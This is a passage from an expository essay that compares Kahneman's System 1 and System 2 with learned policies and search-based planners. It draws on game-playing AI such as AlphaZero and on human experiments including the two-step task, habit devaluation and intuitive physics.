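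The same problem limits what planning can do in new situations. In the spoiled-food example, the planner adapted at once because its search reached the food and its model held the correct new value. A program that stops searching after a few steps has to rely on an estimate from a network trained on old situations. When Hamrick and colleagues put agents in unfamiliar mazes, searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but performance levelled off well below that of an agent trained on those mazes. Bengio expected System 2 to handle unfamiliar situations, but in this test the planner did so only to the extent that its fast network could.

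More search is not always better during training either. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) gave an AlphaGo Zero-style learner a fixed total time and varied the number of simulations before each action. The best number was 8 for balancing a pole and 32 for two driving tasks. In one driving task, the learner completed 750 practice runs with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. The network learned from poor search results when there was too little search, and saw too few situations when there was too much. Moerland and colleagues suggested that the way policy and search improve each other might help explain why people have both a System 1 and a System 2. Their evidence comes from three simple control tasks with three runs per setting, so the suggestion is speculative.

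A programmer can also use more training and less search, or the reverse, to reach the same strength of play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models for Hex and varied the amount of search they did in play. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search, until no search was left to remove. Suppose a program uses 1,000 units of computation for training and 15 units per move for search. With 10,000 units of training, it could play equally well with 1 unit of search per move, and the savings in search would make up for the extra 9,000 units after about 640 moves. Jones had assumed that search needed much less computation than training to achieve the same result, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones came to think the key difference was that search has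 to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for all positions.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that shows how far a policy can replace search in chess. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best, without working out any later position. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorization cannot explain this score.

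The network still did not fully replace search. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, and Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues thought that closing the gap might take a different network design or better training, not just a larger network. The Leela team has since worked on network design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows its network finding a famous long king march from a game by the grandmaster Nigel Short, and presents this as an example of long-term planning. Such a network might carry out something like a search internally, but it is impossible to tell from its moves alone.

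In the mapping to System 1 and System 2, grandmaster-level moves therefore don't prove that a program is planning when it chooses them. The quality of a decision depends on all the computation behind it, and a program can do much of that computation long before the position arises.

### How do the programs compare with human players?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that players planned further ahead as they became more skilled. The study used a version of four-in-a-row, which is simpler than chess but still rewards thinking several moves ahead, and estimated each player's planning depth by fitting a computational model to their moves. The result suggests that practice does not simply move work from System 2 to System 1, because experts would then need to look ahead less than beginners.

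*Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study by Gobet and Waters (2023), notes that psychologists have long argued about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two explanations are compatible. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers attributed the better planning to faster and more accurate pattern recognition. Similarly, in a program like AlphaGo Zero, a better network lets the same number of simulations go deeper into the lines that matter. In both cases, the player still uses both processes, and improving the fast one makes the slow one more effective.

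Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for the same development in AlphaZero. They found that with training its value estimates improved and it planned more deeply, as people do. But the quality of its policy contributed most to its strength. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' result that search helps mostly by improving the trained network.

Strong play can also hide gaps that a person would not have. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that a version trained on four-in-a-row played the game well but failed 93% of puzzles. Its network lacked some features that people use to judge a position, and adding a value function based on human play improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. The method does not have this weakness in general, since AlphaZero with search solved 95.6% of Ruoss and colleagues' chess puzzles. The four-in-a-row program may have failed because its puzzles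 contained positions that rarely came up when it played itself.

People and programs differ most at the start of learning. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games and estimated who would win, without playing them. The researchers compared these estimates with those of several models. The model that matched people's estimates best simulates a few complete games between players who look one move ahead and judge each move by whether it advances their own goal or blocks their opponent's.

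This model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as any model could, given how consistent the answers were. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search for 60%. The first model best matched the spread of people's answers when it used around six imagined games. It also captured much of how beginners chose their moves when they did play.

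The games were variations on tic-tac-toe, so participants already knew what a threat was and why to block it. Their first guesses were sensible, so a handful of simulations was enough. AlphaGo Zero started with random guesses, ran 1,600 simulations per move, and took hours of self-play to get past greedily capturing stones as human beginners do.

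## Do people's choices show both a learned policy and a planner?

Psychologists can only infer how a person decides, mostly from the person's choices. A devaluation test gives them one chance to do this, when the outcome loses its value. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which repeats much the same test on every trial. Much of the evidence that people combine model-free learning with planning comes from this task.

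### The two-step task

On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a blue pair of options 70% of the time and a red pair 30% of the time. Choosing B does the reverse. The person then picks one option from the pair and wins either money or nothing. The chance of winning with each of the four options drifts between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning, but the 70% and 30% never change. Participants know that each symbol leads mainly to one pair, but they have to find out which.

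Trials on which a person wins after a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, which rarely leads to red, but lands on red and wins. A model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of red's value and, since B usually leads to red, becomes more likely to switch to B.

For example, let all the values start at 0.5 and the learning rate be 0.5. The win raises the value of the red option to 0.75. The planner then works out the two symbols from the transition probabilities and the best option in each pair:

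Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A model-free learner that passes the whole prediction error back to its first choice now has Q_MF(A) = 0.75, while Q_MF(B) is still 0.5. Daw and colleagues assumed that a person might compute both sets of values and choose according to a weighted average:

Q = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

A pure planner has *w* = 1 and a pure model-free learner has *w* = 0. The table shows how often each would choose A again after a win if it followed the softmax rule with the randomness estimated for the median participant.

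| Transition before the win | Model-free learner (w = 0) | Mixture (w = 0.39) | Planner (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common (A led to blue)** | 79% | 73% | 63% |
| **Rare (A led to red)** | 79% | 64% | 37% |

The 17 participants made choices like those in the middle column. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect was weaker after rare transitions, as planning predicts. The median estimate of *w* was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.29 and 0.59. A model that allowed a mixture of planning and model-free learning also explained the choices better than either alone.

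The mixture is clearer in the group than in individuals. Reward had a reliably positive effect in 14 people and the sign of planning was reliable in 10, but only seven people showed both. A *w* of 0.39 could come from a person who averages two values on each trial, or from one who plans on some trials and follows cached values on the others. These could produce similar estimates because Daw and colleagues assumed that each person's *w* stayed constant.

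Brain scans taken during the task did not show two separate systems either. Many neuroscientists believed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflects the prediction errors of a purely model-free learner. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected planned values, and more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. They suggested that a world model's predictions might help train the fast system, which would then store the results of planning and use them later without planning again, a form of distillation. But scanner signals in this region have several possible sources, so the planned part may not come from the same cells as the model-free part.

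### Planning and effort

If planning belongs to System 2, a demanding second task should interfere with it. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on model-free learning while doing a second task, and that the balance shifted from trial to trial as the second task came and went. Their choice times also reflected how much computation their strategy needed. Both results suggest that planning belongs to System 2, because Kahneman recognised System 2 by these two signs.

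Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, tested whether this would still be true after practice. On trials with a second task, two digits of different sizes appeared above the symbols for a fifth of a second. At the end of the trial, participants had to say which side had shown the digit with the higher value or the one printed larger, without knowing in advance which they would be asked. One group of 22 people had trials with the second task from the first day. Another 23 practised the two-step task alone for two days and first saw the digits on the third.

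Remembering the digits lowered *w* by 0.12 on average in people new to the task, but made no detectable difference in those who had practised for two days. The group that did both tasks every day also improved, and its *w* under load rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

The second task still made people who had practised adjust more slowly to recent rewards and choose more randomly, but the balance between the two strategies stayed about the same. With only 23 people, the study could also have missed a small effect of the second task on planning.

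These results don't fit the mapping well, since it implies that choices based on a world model should take effort. Planning itself may have become automatic, as the paper's title claims. Economides and colleagues also offered two explanations in which people no longer planned when they chose. People might have worked out the consequences of a win at the end of the trial and stored the result, much as a Dyna agent rehearses between trips. Or they might have learned a shortcut, such as crediting a win to the other symbol whenever the transition was rare. The shortcut produces the same switch from A to B as planning does, but without predicting where B leads.

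### Rules that look like planning

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated two agents that use shortcuts of this kind on a simplified task. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each colour has a single option, which wins 80% of the time during good periods and 20% during bad ones.

One agent treats the result of the last trial as a cue. It distinguishes four situations (a win or a loss, on blue or red) and, with enough practice, learns a rule for each by trial and error, such as "after a win on red, choose B". The other agent keeps a running guess about which colour is in its good period, and has a fixed response to each guess. Neither agent works out where a symbol leads, but both switch after a rare win as a planner would, and both win more often than an ordinary model-free learner. A well-trained animal therefore has an incentive to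 find such rules. People might also find them, and Akam and colleagues pointed out that the rules could in principle imitate planning in the original task too.

These agents are policies in the sense used for the mapping because they turn a situation directly into an action. They look like planners only because their description of the situation includes what happened on the last trial. An ordinary model-free learner treats every first step as the same situation, "choose A or B", so it cannot learn a separate response for each kind of previous trial.

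An experimenter can make the rules fail by occasionally swapping the common and rare transitions, as in a version for mice described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. Once A has become the usual way to red, the rule "after a win on red, choose B" no longer works, and the agent has to learn its rules again. A planner only has to correct its model of where A and B lead. But this safeguard is hard to use with people. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave 42 volunteers a task with such swaps in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, and it was too complex for most of them.

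Akam and colleagues also found a fault in the usual analysis. In the simplified task, even a model-free learner was more likely to repeat its choice after a common win than after a rare one. Common wins occur mostly when the learner already strongly prefers the better symbol, so an existing preference looked like a response to the last trial. Adding a term for whether the person chose the better symbol corrects the error.

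### Does planning pay?

People may also plan little in the original task because planning doesn't help them win more. Akam and colleagues tuned a planner and a model-free learner to win as often as possible. The planner won 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner 55.8%. An agent that chose between A and B at random, and learned only which coloured options to pick, did about as well. Choosing at random throughout would win 50%.

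Kool and colleagues found the same absence of any advantage across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and traced it to five features of the task:

- The chances of winning stay between 25% and 75%, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- The chances drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up.
- A planner that correctly aims for red still lands on blue 30% of the time.
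- Each colour offers two options, so both colours often have a good one and it matters less which colour comes up.
- A single win or loss gives little information about an option's chance of winning.

By a rough calculation, people gain little from choosing the right symbol. With two options in each pair and chances of winning that range from 25% to 75%, the best blue option and the best red option differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Even a person who always knew which colour was better, and chose the right symbol for it, would reach that colour on 70% of trials instead of the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They would therefore win fewer than three extra trials in a hundred.

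Kool and colleagues changed all five features in a new version of the task. Rewards are in points, vary widely and change faster, each second-stage state has only one option, and transitions are certain. Without rare transitions, the researchers needed another way to tell the strategies apart, so they began each trial with one of two pairs of first choices, both leading to the same two second-stage states. A planner that learns from one pair that a state gives many points can use this when it starts from the other pair, but a model-free learner stores separate values for each pair and has to learn this twice.

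In this version planning earned more, and people planned more than in the original task without being told to. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, then tested whether people learn from experience how much planning a situation demands, and concluded that this demand does guide the balance between planning and the learned policy. So the median *w* of 0.39, which Daw and colleagues measured in a task where a sensible person might not bother to plan, is not a fixed property of human decision-making.

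### Planning with the wrong model

Another objection is that people in the two-step task may be planning, but with mistaken ideas about how the task works. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall that rewards in one of their experiments had a negative effect on choices, which neither model-free learning nor correct planning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a cause for every event. In one version, participants were musicians who flew on magic carpets to play for genies on two mountains. With the new instructions, the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

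A misunderstanding can make a planner look model-free. Suppose a participant thinks the transitions change from time to time. She chooses A, unexpectedly lands on red and wins. She concludes that A now leads to red, so she chooses A again to get back there. She planned with a model, but the analysis counts her choice as evidence of model-free learning.

Feher da Silva and Hare published these findings in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), which concludes that well-instructed people show little if any simple model-free influence. Their simulations confirmed that planners with inaccurate models can look like mixtures of model-based and model-free learners. A 2019 version had a blunter title, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*. That version also reported that many participants misunderstood the task in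 important ways, and argued that people form too many different models for a simple division into model-free and model-based learning.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues told participants almost nothing about the task. Participants saw four circles on a screen and had to discover what the keys did, which circle usually followed which, and where the money was. In the first 300 trials, 67 healthy volunteers tended to repeat a choice that had been rewarded, whether the transition had been common or rare. After 900 trials, only ten of them showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the remaining volunteers, and 21 of those planned in the next session, compared with one of the other 16, who received no explanation.

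Participants had learned something about the transitions long before this. In the first session, they pressed the next key after about 400 milliseconds when the transition was common and after about 510 when it was rare. They had learned which circle to expect well enough to prepare for it, but they showed no detectable sign of using this knowledge to choose between the first two. Planning therefore requires both predicting what comes next and using the prediction to compare actions.

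Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation directly. They fitted three simulated planners with mistaken beliefs to the uninstructed choices, and all three fitted worse than the standard models. This is evidence against people having made those three mistakes, though they could have made many others.

Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with the story instructions. People planned more with better instructions, but a win still made them more likely to repeat their choice regardless of the transition. This effect was stronger when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so that choosing it always required the same key press. The influence of position is easier to explain by an association between a picture and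 a movement than by a misunderstanding of the task.

Both sides can therefore agree that people plan much more when they know how a task works, and that they learn how it works more easily from an explanation than from experience. They disagree about how much reward-driven learning remains once people understand the task. The results of Luna and colleagues suggest that some remains, but less than the original experiments implied.

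### Habits in rats and people

In Economides and colleagues' experiment, three days of practice made people behave less like model-free learners. Long practice should have the opposite effect if model-free learning explains habits. The researchers attributed the result to the changing payoffs, which forced participants to keep switching actions, so they practised using the task's structure rather than repeating any one action for long. To produce a habit, an experimenter has to make someone repeat the same action in the same situation many times.

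Adams and Dickinson developed the standard demonstration, a devaluation test on rats that have learned to press a lever for food pellets. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how experimenters devalue the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them feel sick after eating some. Moderately trained rats then press the lever less than rats that still want the food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

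Long training does not always produce a habit, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many devaluation studies found none after extensive training, including a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions that each produced a different food. Akam and colleagues explain that using two actions lets the experimenter check that devaluation reduces one particular action and not the animal's general willingness to work. But an animal that alternates between two actions for two foods may have more reason to keep track of which action produces which food.

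For years, the evidence for an effect of long training in people came from one 2009 experiment with 31 participants. Tricomi and co-authors trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for one day.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in this way. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that no more shocks would come there, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and another used points or similar rewards that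 participants were later told were worthless. The last two repeated the 2009 snack experiment. The groups were larger than a calculation based on the 2009 result required, but longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments.

This does not show that people have no habits. Even three days of key presses is short compared with years of driving the same route, and a participant who has just watched someone unplug an electrode is likely to think about what the pedal is for. De Wit and colleagues concluded that the tests may be insensitive to how long people have trained. They also pointed out that, in all such tests, a person who keeps working for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may just be poor at goal-directed control. Psychiatrists had used failures on these tests as evidence that people with compulsive disorders form habits too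 readily, but weaker planning would explain the failures equally well.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, that a person who keeps responding may still want the outcome because the procedure failed to make it worthless. The experimenter would then mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. This is harder to rule out with a student who has been told that some points no longer count than with a rat that has had enough pellets.

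Some researchers now look for habits in how long people take to choose. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) used a task in which people learn which of two cartoon aliens will give the best diamond for each kind of cookie. After several days of training, the experimenters make some diamonds worthless. According to the paper, a habit appears in this task as a delay in switching to the other alien, even when the person chooses correctly. An experiment that counted only choices would miss this delay, which one would expect if a fast policy proposed the old action and a slower process had to overrule it.

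### Habits without values

All these experiments are based on the assumption that a habit depends on cached value, a view that *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* calls the model-free account of habit. The psychologists Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits store no values, and that an action becomes a habit because the person repeats it.

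Each action in a situation has a habit strength *H* between 0 and 1. Whenever the person acts, the strength of the chosen action rises and that of every other action falls:

H ← H + α × (1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H + α × (0 − H) for the others

This rule doesn't include reward. Reward affects habits only indirectly, because a goal-directed process tends to choose actions that bring rewards, and repeating those actions turns them into habits.

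The theory and cached values make different predictions in the spoiled-food example. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 has turned left 25 times for good food, giving it a habit strength for left of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. After the food spoils, a cached value falls with every unrewarded left turn, so a model-free learner eventually corrects itself. Under the theory, each of those turns makes the habit slightly stronger, because the agent is still turning left. Only the goal-directed process can break the habit, by choosing right often enough to build a competing one, which takes seven right turns in this example.

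Such a habit is just a policy, like the network that copied a planner's answers in the spoiled-food example. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, System 1 habits correspond more closely to a policy than to cached values, and people are wrong to equate "habitual" with "model-free", as they usually do.

The two-step task offers some support for a habit without values. Daw and colleagues' participants responded to rewards and transitions, but they also generally tended to repeat their last first-stage choice whether or not it had been rewarded, which is what such a habit would produce. Modellers usually treat this tendency as a nuisance to allow for. It may have other causes too. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, it grew after participants heard how the task worked, and an explanation should not suddenly strengthen a habit.

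However, a habit of this kind cannot explain why people are more likely to repeat a choice after a win than after a loss, because making the choice strengthens the habit by the same amount either way. If planning with a mistaken model does not fully explain this effect, as the results of Luna and colleagues suggest, then people also learn from reward without a model. Human choices would then reflect at least three influences: a policy strengthened by repetition, values or associations strengthened by reward, and a planner. The standard analysis of the two-step task measures only the last two against each other, so a low *w* is poor evidence that somebody is acting out of habit.

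## What do System 1 and System 2 do that policies and planners do not?

In both the devaluation test and the two-step task, subjects choose between actions that can earn a reward. Policies and planners are designed for such choices, but many of Kahneman's examples don't involve one. People use System 1 when they notice hostility in a voice, even before they decide to do anything. They use System 2 to check a logical argument, which doesn't involve forecasting a reward.

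### Impressions and expectations

Much of what Kahneman assigns to System 1 is working out what the situation is, which has to happen before a policy can choose an action. Kahneman opens his book with a photograph of a woman. Readers see at once that she has dark hair, is angry and is about to say something unkind, probably loudly. This gives them a description and a forecast, and they can then respond however they like or not at all.

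An impression can also persist after a person's answer has changed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins on their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines will say that they are equal but still sees one as longer. The definition of a policy covers only the answer, so a policy retrained to answer "equal" would have no error left.

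Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether physical expectations affect how people track objects and hold them in working memory. In *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 people watching three-second animations in which one or two objects crossed a stage and passed behind a screen. Sometimes an object vanished behind the screen, or an extra one came out. These impossible events were irrelevant to the task, which was only to remember the objects' shapes and colours.

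The researchers measured a signal that grows with the number of objects a person is holding in working memory. It drops briefly when the person loses track of which remembered object is which. When an object vanished, the signal dropped 200 to 300 milliseconds after the object should have started to reappear. Since nothing new had appeared, the brain must have been expecting the object. In a second experiment, 16 other people learned there was a hole in the floor behind the screen. With this explanation, they kept track of the objects, although the visible movements were the same.

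The drop also occurs with events that people can fully predict, so it is a sign of lost tracking rather than of surprise in general. The evidence was weaker for extra objects than for missing ones, and ordinary events produced hints of a drop in the first experiment but not in the second.

People form expectations about language just as quickly. The N400, an electrical brain response to a word, is smaller when the word fits what came before. *When peanuts fall in love* (Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2006) used a cartoon-like story about a peanut. Van Berkum (2008) recounts that "the peanut is in love" produced a smaller response at its last word than "the peanut is salted", although an expectation cached from past sentences would have favoured "salted". People's expectations followed facts they had just learned about an imaginary world, much as the planner in the spoiled-food example uses a report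 it has just received.

Listeners also take account of who is speaking. According to *The neural integration of speaker and message*, when someone with an upper-class accent says "I have a large tattoo on my back", listeners' brains respond to the mismatch within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of the mismatched word. In *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, a speaker's accent affected whether people took "bonnet" to mean a hat or part of a car. Similar effects appeared in speeded tasks that left no time to weigh the two meanings. These expectations change with experience. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* gives the example of a child who says "I drink whisky every night", which is surprising at first but less so if the child keeps describing an adult way of life.

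### A model or a set of cues?

Fast predictions could come from memorized cues rather than a model. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with squash. A new player might notice that a ball that bounces above the service line usually comes back over her head, but this cue doesn't help her play pool. A player who predicts the ball's path from its speed, softness and angle can apply the same knowledge to pool by changing only the quantities.

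The researchers gave 71 people five tasks, such as predicting which way a tower of blocks would fall and judging a canister's weight from the way someone lifted it. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.5. Differences in working memory and spatial reasoning did not explain this shared ability. This suggests that people use general physical knowledge rather than a separate set of cues for each task. Because the ability is distinct from working memory, it does not look like a product of System 2, though the study measured accuracy but not speed.

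People can judge in a fraction of a second whether a stack of ten blocks will fall, and they are right about 70% of the time. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* argues that this skill is unlikely to come from visual experience alone, because ten blocks have at least 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements. That number is weak evidence by itself, since the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also chose good moves in positions it had never seen. The paper's better argument is that four-month-old infants, who have seen little of the world, already expect an unsupported box to fall. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes a long-standing rival theory, that people learn rules from experience and apply them to situations that look similar.

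Expectations about stability may even affect memory. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026) showed people a tower for one second and asked them to rebuild it on a computer, without mentioning stability. Of 56 unstable six-block towers, participants rebuilt 36 as more stable than the original and only nine as less stable. Of 32 four-block towers, which are easier to remember, they rebuilt 18 as more stable and one as less stable. A built-in expectation of stability would explain this, but so would an urge to tidy the tower, or a memory that each block rested securely on the one below.

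Together, these experiments show that a fast process need not be model-free. But most of them concern predictions about events, whereas a planner's world model predicts the results of the agent's own actions. Quick actions need some anticipation too. *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics* notes that people have to compensate for a delay of about 150 to 200 milliseconds between seeing and moving. Someone catching a ball therefore has to reach for where it will be. But a trained policy could learn to do this without computing the ball's path, so successful anticipation does not prove that a person used a model to choose the movement.

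### Would a trained policy make the same mistakes?

Kahneman is best known for his work on System 1's systematic errors, many of which arise because people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Suppose someone hears about a "meek and tidy soul with a passion for detail" and has to guess whether he is a librarian or a farmer. People tend to judge the probability that he is a librarian by how much he resembles the stereotype, which is easier than allowing for how many librarians and farmers there are.

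Suppose a town has 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, and the description fits 40% of the librarians but only 4% of the farmers. It then fits 40 librarians and 80 farmers, so guessing "farmer" is right two times in three, even though a librarian is ten times as likely as a farmer to fit it.

A policy rewarded for each correct guess about people from this town would learn to answer "farmer". It would not need the number of farmers as an input, because that number would already have affected how often each answer was rewarded. It would wrongly answer "librarian" if its training examples had contained equal numbers of farmers and librarians, or if it had been rewarded for judging resemblance and was then asked about probability. Both errors come from a difference between training and use, and training on the right examples or the right question would fix them.

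In Kahneman's explanation, by contrast, the person may understand the question and know that farmers outnumber librarians, but the resemblance comes to mind automatically and System 2 accepts it. A supporter of the mapping could say that everyday life has trained people to judge by resemblance. That may be true, but it is hard to test without a record of which judgments have earned people rewards.

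Another error fits the mapping better. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move won or lost a fixed number of points, and people knew on each trial how many moves they had, from two to eight. Moving from box 6 to box 1 lost 20 points but gave access to a large reward on a later move. With at least two moves left, people correctly chose this move 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the reward and should have taken the other route, which gained 20 points, but they still went to box 1 about 40% of the time.

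These people behaved as if they had asked "Is this usually a good place to be?" and ignored how many moves they had left. A cached value that averages over past trials would produce the same error for the same reason. Huys and colleagues similarly explained the error as a learned attraction to boxes that had been rewarding on average. The answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle is harder to trace to a particular cached value.

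### System 2 work that is not planning

Someone working out 27 × 14 usually doesn't compare possible actions, because the procedure they learned at school fixes each step. In reinforcement-learning terms, this is closer to following a learned policy whose actions are mental steps than to searching a tree. The task takes effort because it loads working memory, not because it involves looking ahead.

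Finding a proof and checking one both belong to System 2, but only finding one resembles planning. AlphaProof has to search because many steps could come next in an unfinished proof. A person checking a finished proof only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

System 2 also includes following instructions that conflict with a habit. In one of Kahneman's exercises, readers say whether each word in a list is printed in upper or lower case. This is hard when the words are "upper" and "lower", because readers cannot help reading them. Game-playing programs can also overrule a first response. In Expert Iteration, the search rejects the network's top-ranked move if simulations show that it leads to losses. But Kahneman's readers already know from the instruction what to say, so they do not need to discover that reading the words aloud would be a mistake.

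People can also use System 2 to change what they notice automatically. Someone meeting a white-haired relative at a busy station can decide to look for white hair, which makes them more likely to spot her. AlphaZero's search has no similar effect on its network, which evaluates a position the same way throughout a game. A closer match would be a network that receives a goal as an extra input, with a separate process that sets the goal.

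Keith Stanovich, who helped to name the two systems, considers another ability central to System 2. He calls it decoupling, which means holding a supposition in mind while keeping it apart from what one believes. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone does this, since she does not start to believe that bananas make calls. Adults need the same ability to judge an argument by its logic:

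- All living things need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are living things.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, but the fault is easy to miss in the first because its conclusion is true. To find it, a person has to ignore what they know about roses and ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Planning requires a limited form of decoupling. A chess program has to keep the positions in its search tree separate from the actual position on the board. But it searches only legal moves, and the rules stay fixed. Decoupling also lets people reason from premises they consider false, even when they aren't choosing an action.

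Reasoning about what might have happened also goes beyond ordinary planning because it must take into account what did happen. Suppose rain falls on one night in ten and ruins the food on both the left and right paths. An agent that did not notice the weather sets out expecting a 90% chance of good food on either path. It goes left and finds the food ruined. If it repeats its original forecast when asked what it would have found on the right, it will answer that the food was probably good. The correct answer is that the food was certainly ruined, because the ruined food on the left shows that it rained.

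In *Foundation models are not the brain*, Trappenberg places this kind of reasoning at the top of a ladder of causation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, such as noticing that smokers get cancer more often. The middle rung is intervention, such as predicting what would happen if people stopped smoking. That depends on what causes the association. In Trappenberg's hypothetical example, anxiety causes both smoking and cancer, so stopping smoking would not help. A planner's world model has to predict the effects of interventions, because the planner uses those predictions to choose its actions. The top rung concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, which a planner can usually ignore when choosing its next action.

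### Planning outside System 2

Model-based control also occurs in animals, to which Kahneman's description of System 2 does not seem to apply. Moderately trained rats press a lever less when they no longer want the food it delivers, so they can use knowledge of what the lever does. Kahneman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that animals can anticipate what will happen but cannot explain it. He thought that imagining futures and thinking conditionally would be impossible without language and a very large brain. Either the rats' model-based control is not System 2, or System 2 is simpler and more widespread than Kahneman suggested.

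Automatic reactions can interfere with people's planning while it is under way. The task with six boxes tested whether people stop thinking about a path when it reaches a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. The large loss was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third, and the largest reward was 140 for all three. In the first group, pruning didn't lower people's winnings, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. In the other two, it did, because the best path often went through the loss to a larger reward.

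The model of pruning changes the planner's usual calculation, as *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* sets out:

Q(s, a) = points for the move + (1 − γ) × highest Q available in the next state

Here γ is roughly the chance that the person stops thinking ahead after a move. It has one value after a large loss and another after any other move. Suppose a path loses 70 points and then wins 140, for a net gain of 70. If γ is 0.6 after a large loss, the person values the path at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. A person who evaluates the other moves in full would then prefer a path that wins 20 and loses 20, and so give up 70 points.

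The estimated γ was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 people. People also gave large losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but the model explained their choices better with pruning even after the researchers allowed for this extra weight.

Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex, because people did it about as much when it could lower their score as when it could not. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups. But people in the two groups where pruning could lower scores did lose points by it. Haste probably doesn't explain the pruning. In *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, participants had nine seconds to plan before entering their moves, and the model with pruning again fit their choices best.

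AlphaZero's network also steers the search away from some moves, but it learns which ones from the results of earlier searches. Human pruning seems less responsive to results. Huys and colleagues compare it to the behaviour of pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food, even when every peck cancels the food. A model-free learner would stop, because pecking is never rewarded. *Models of morality* therefore treats such reflexes, called Pavlovian responses, as a third system alongside model-free and model-based control. Kahneman's System 1 covers both learned habits and innate reactions, such as fear of spiders, so a policy learned from rewards can account for only part of it.

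### Two systems with different aims

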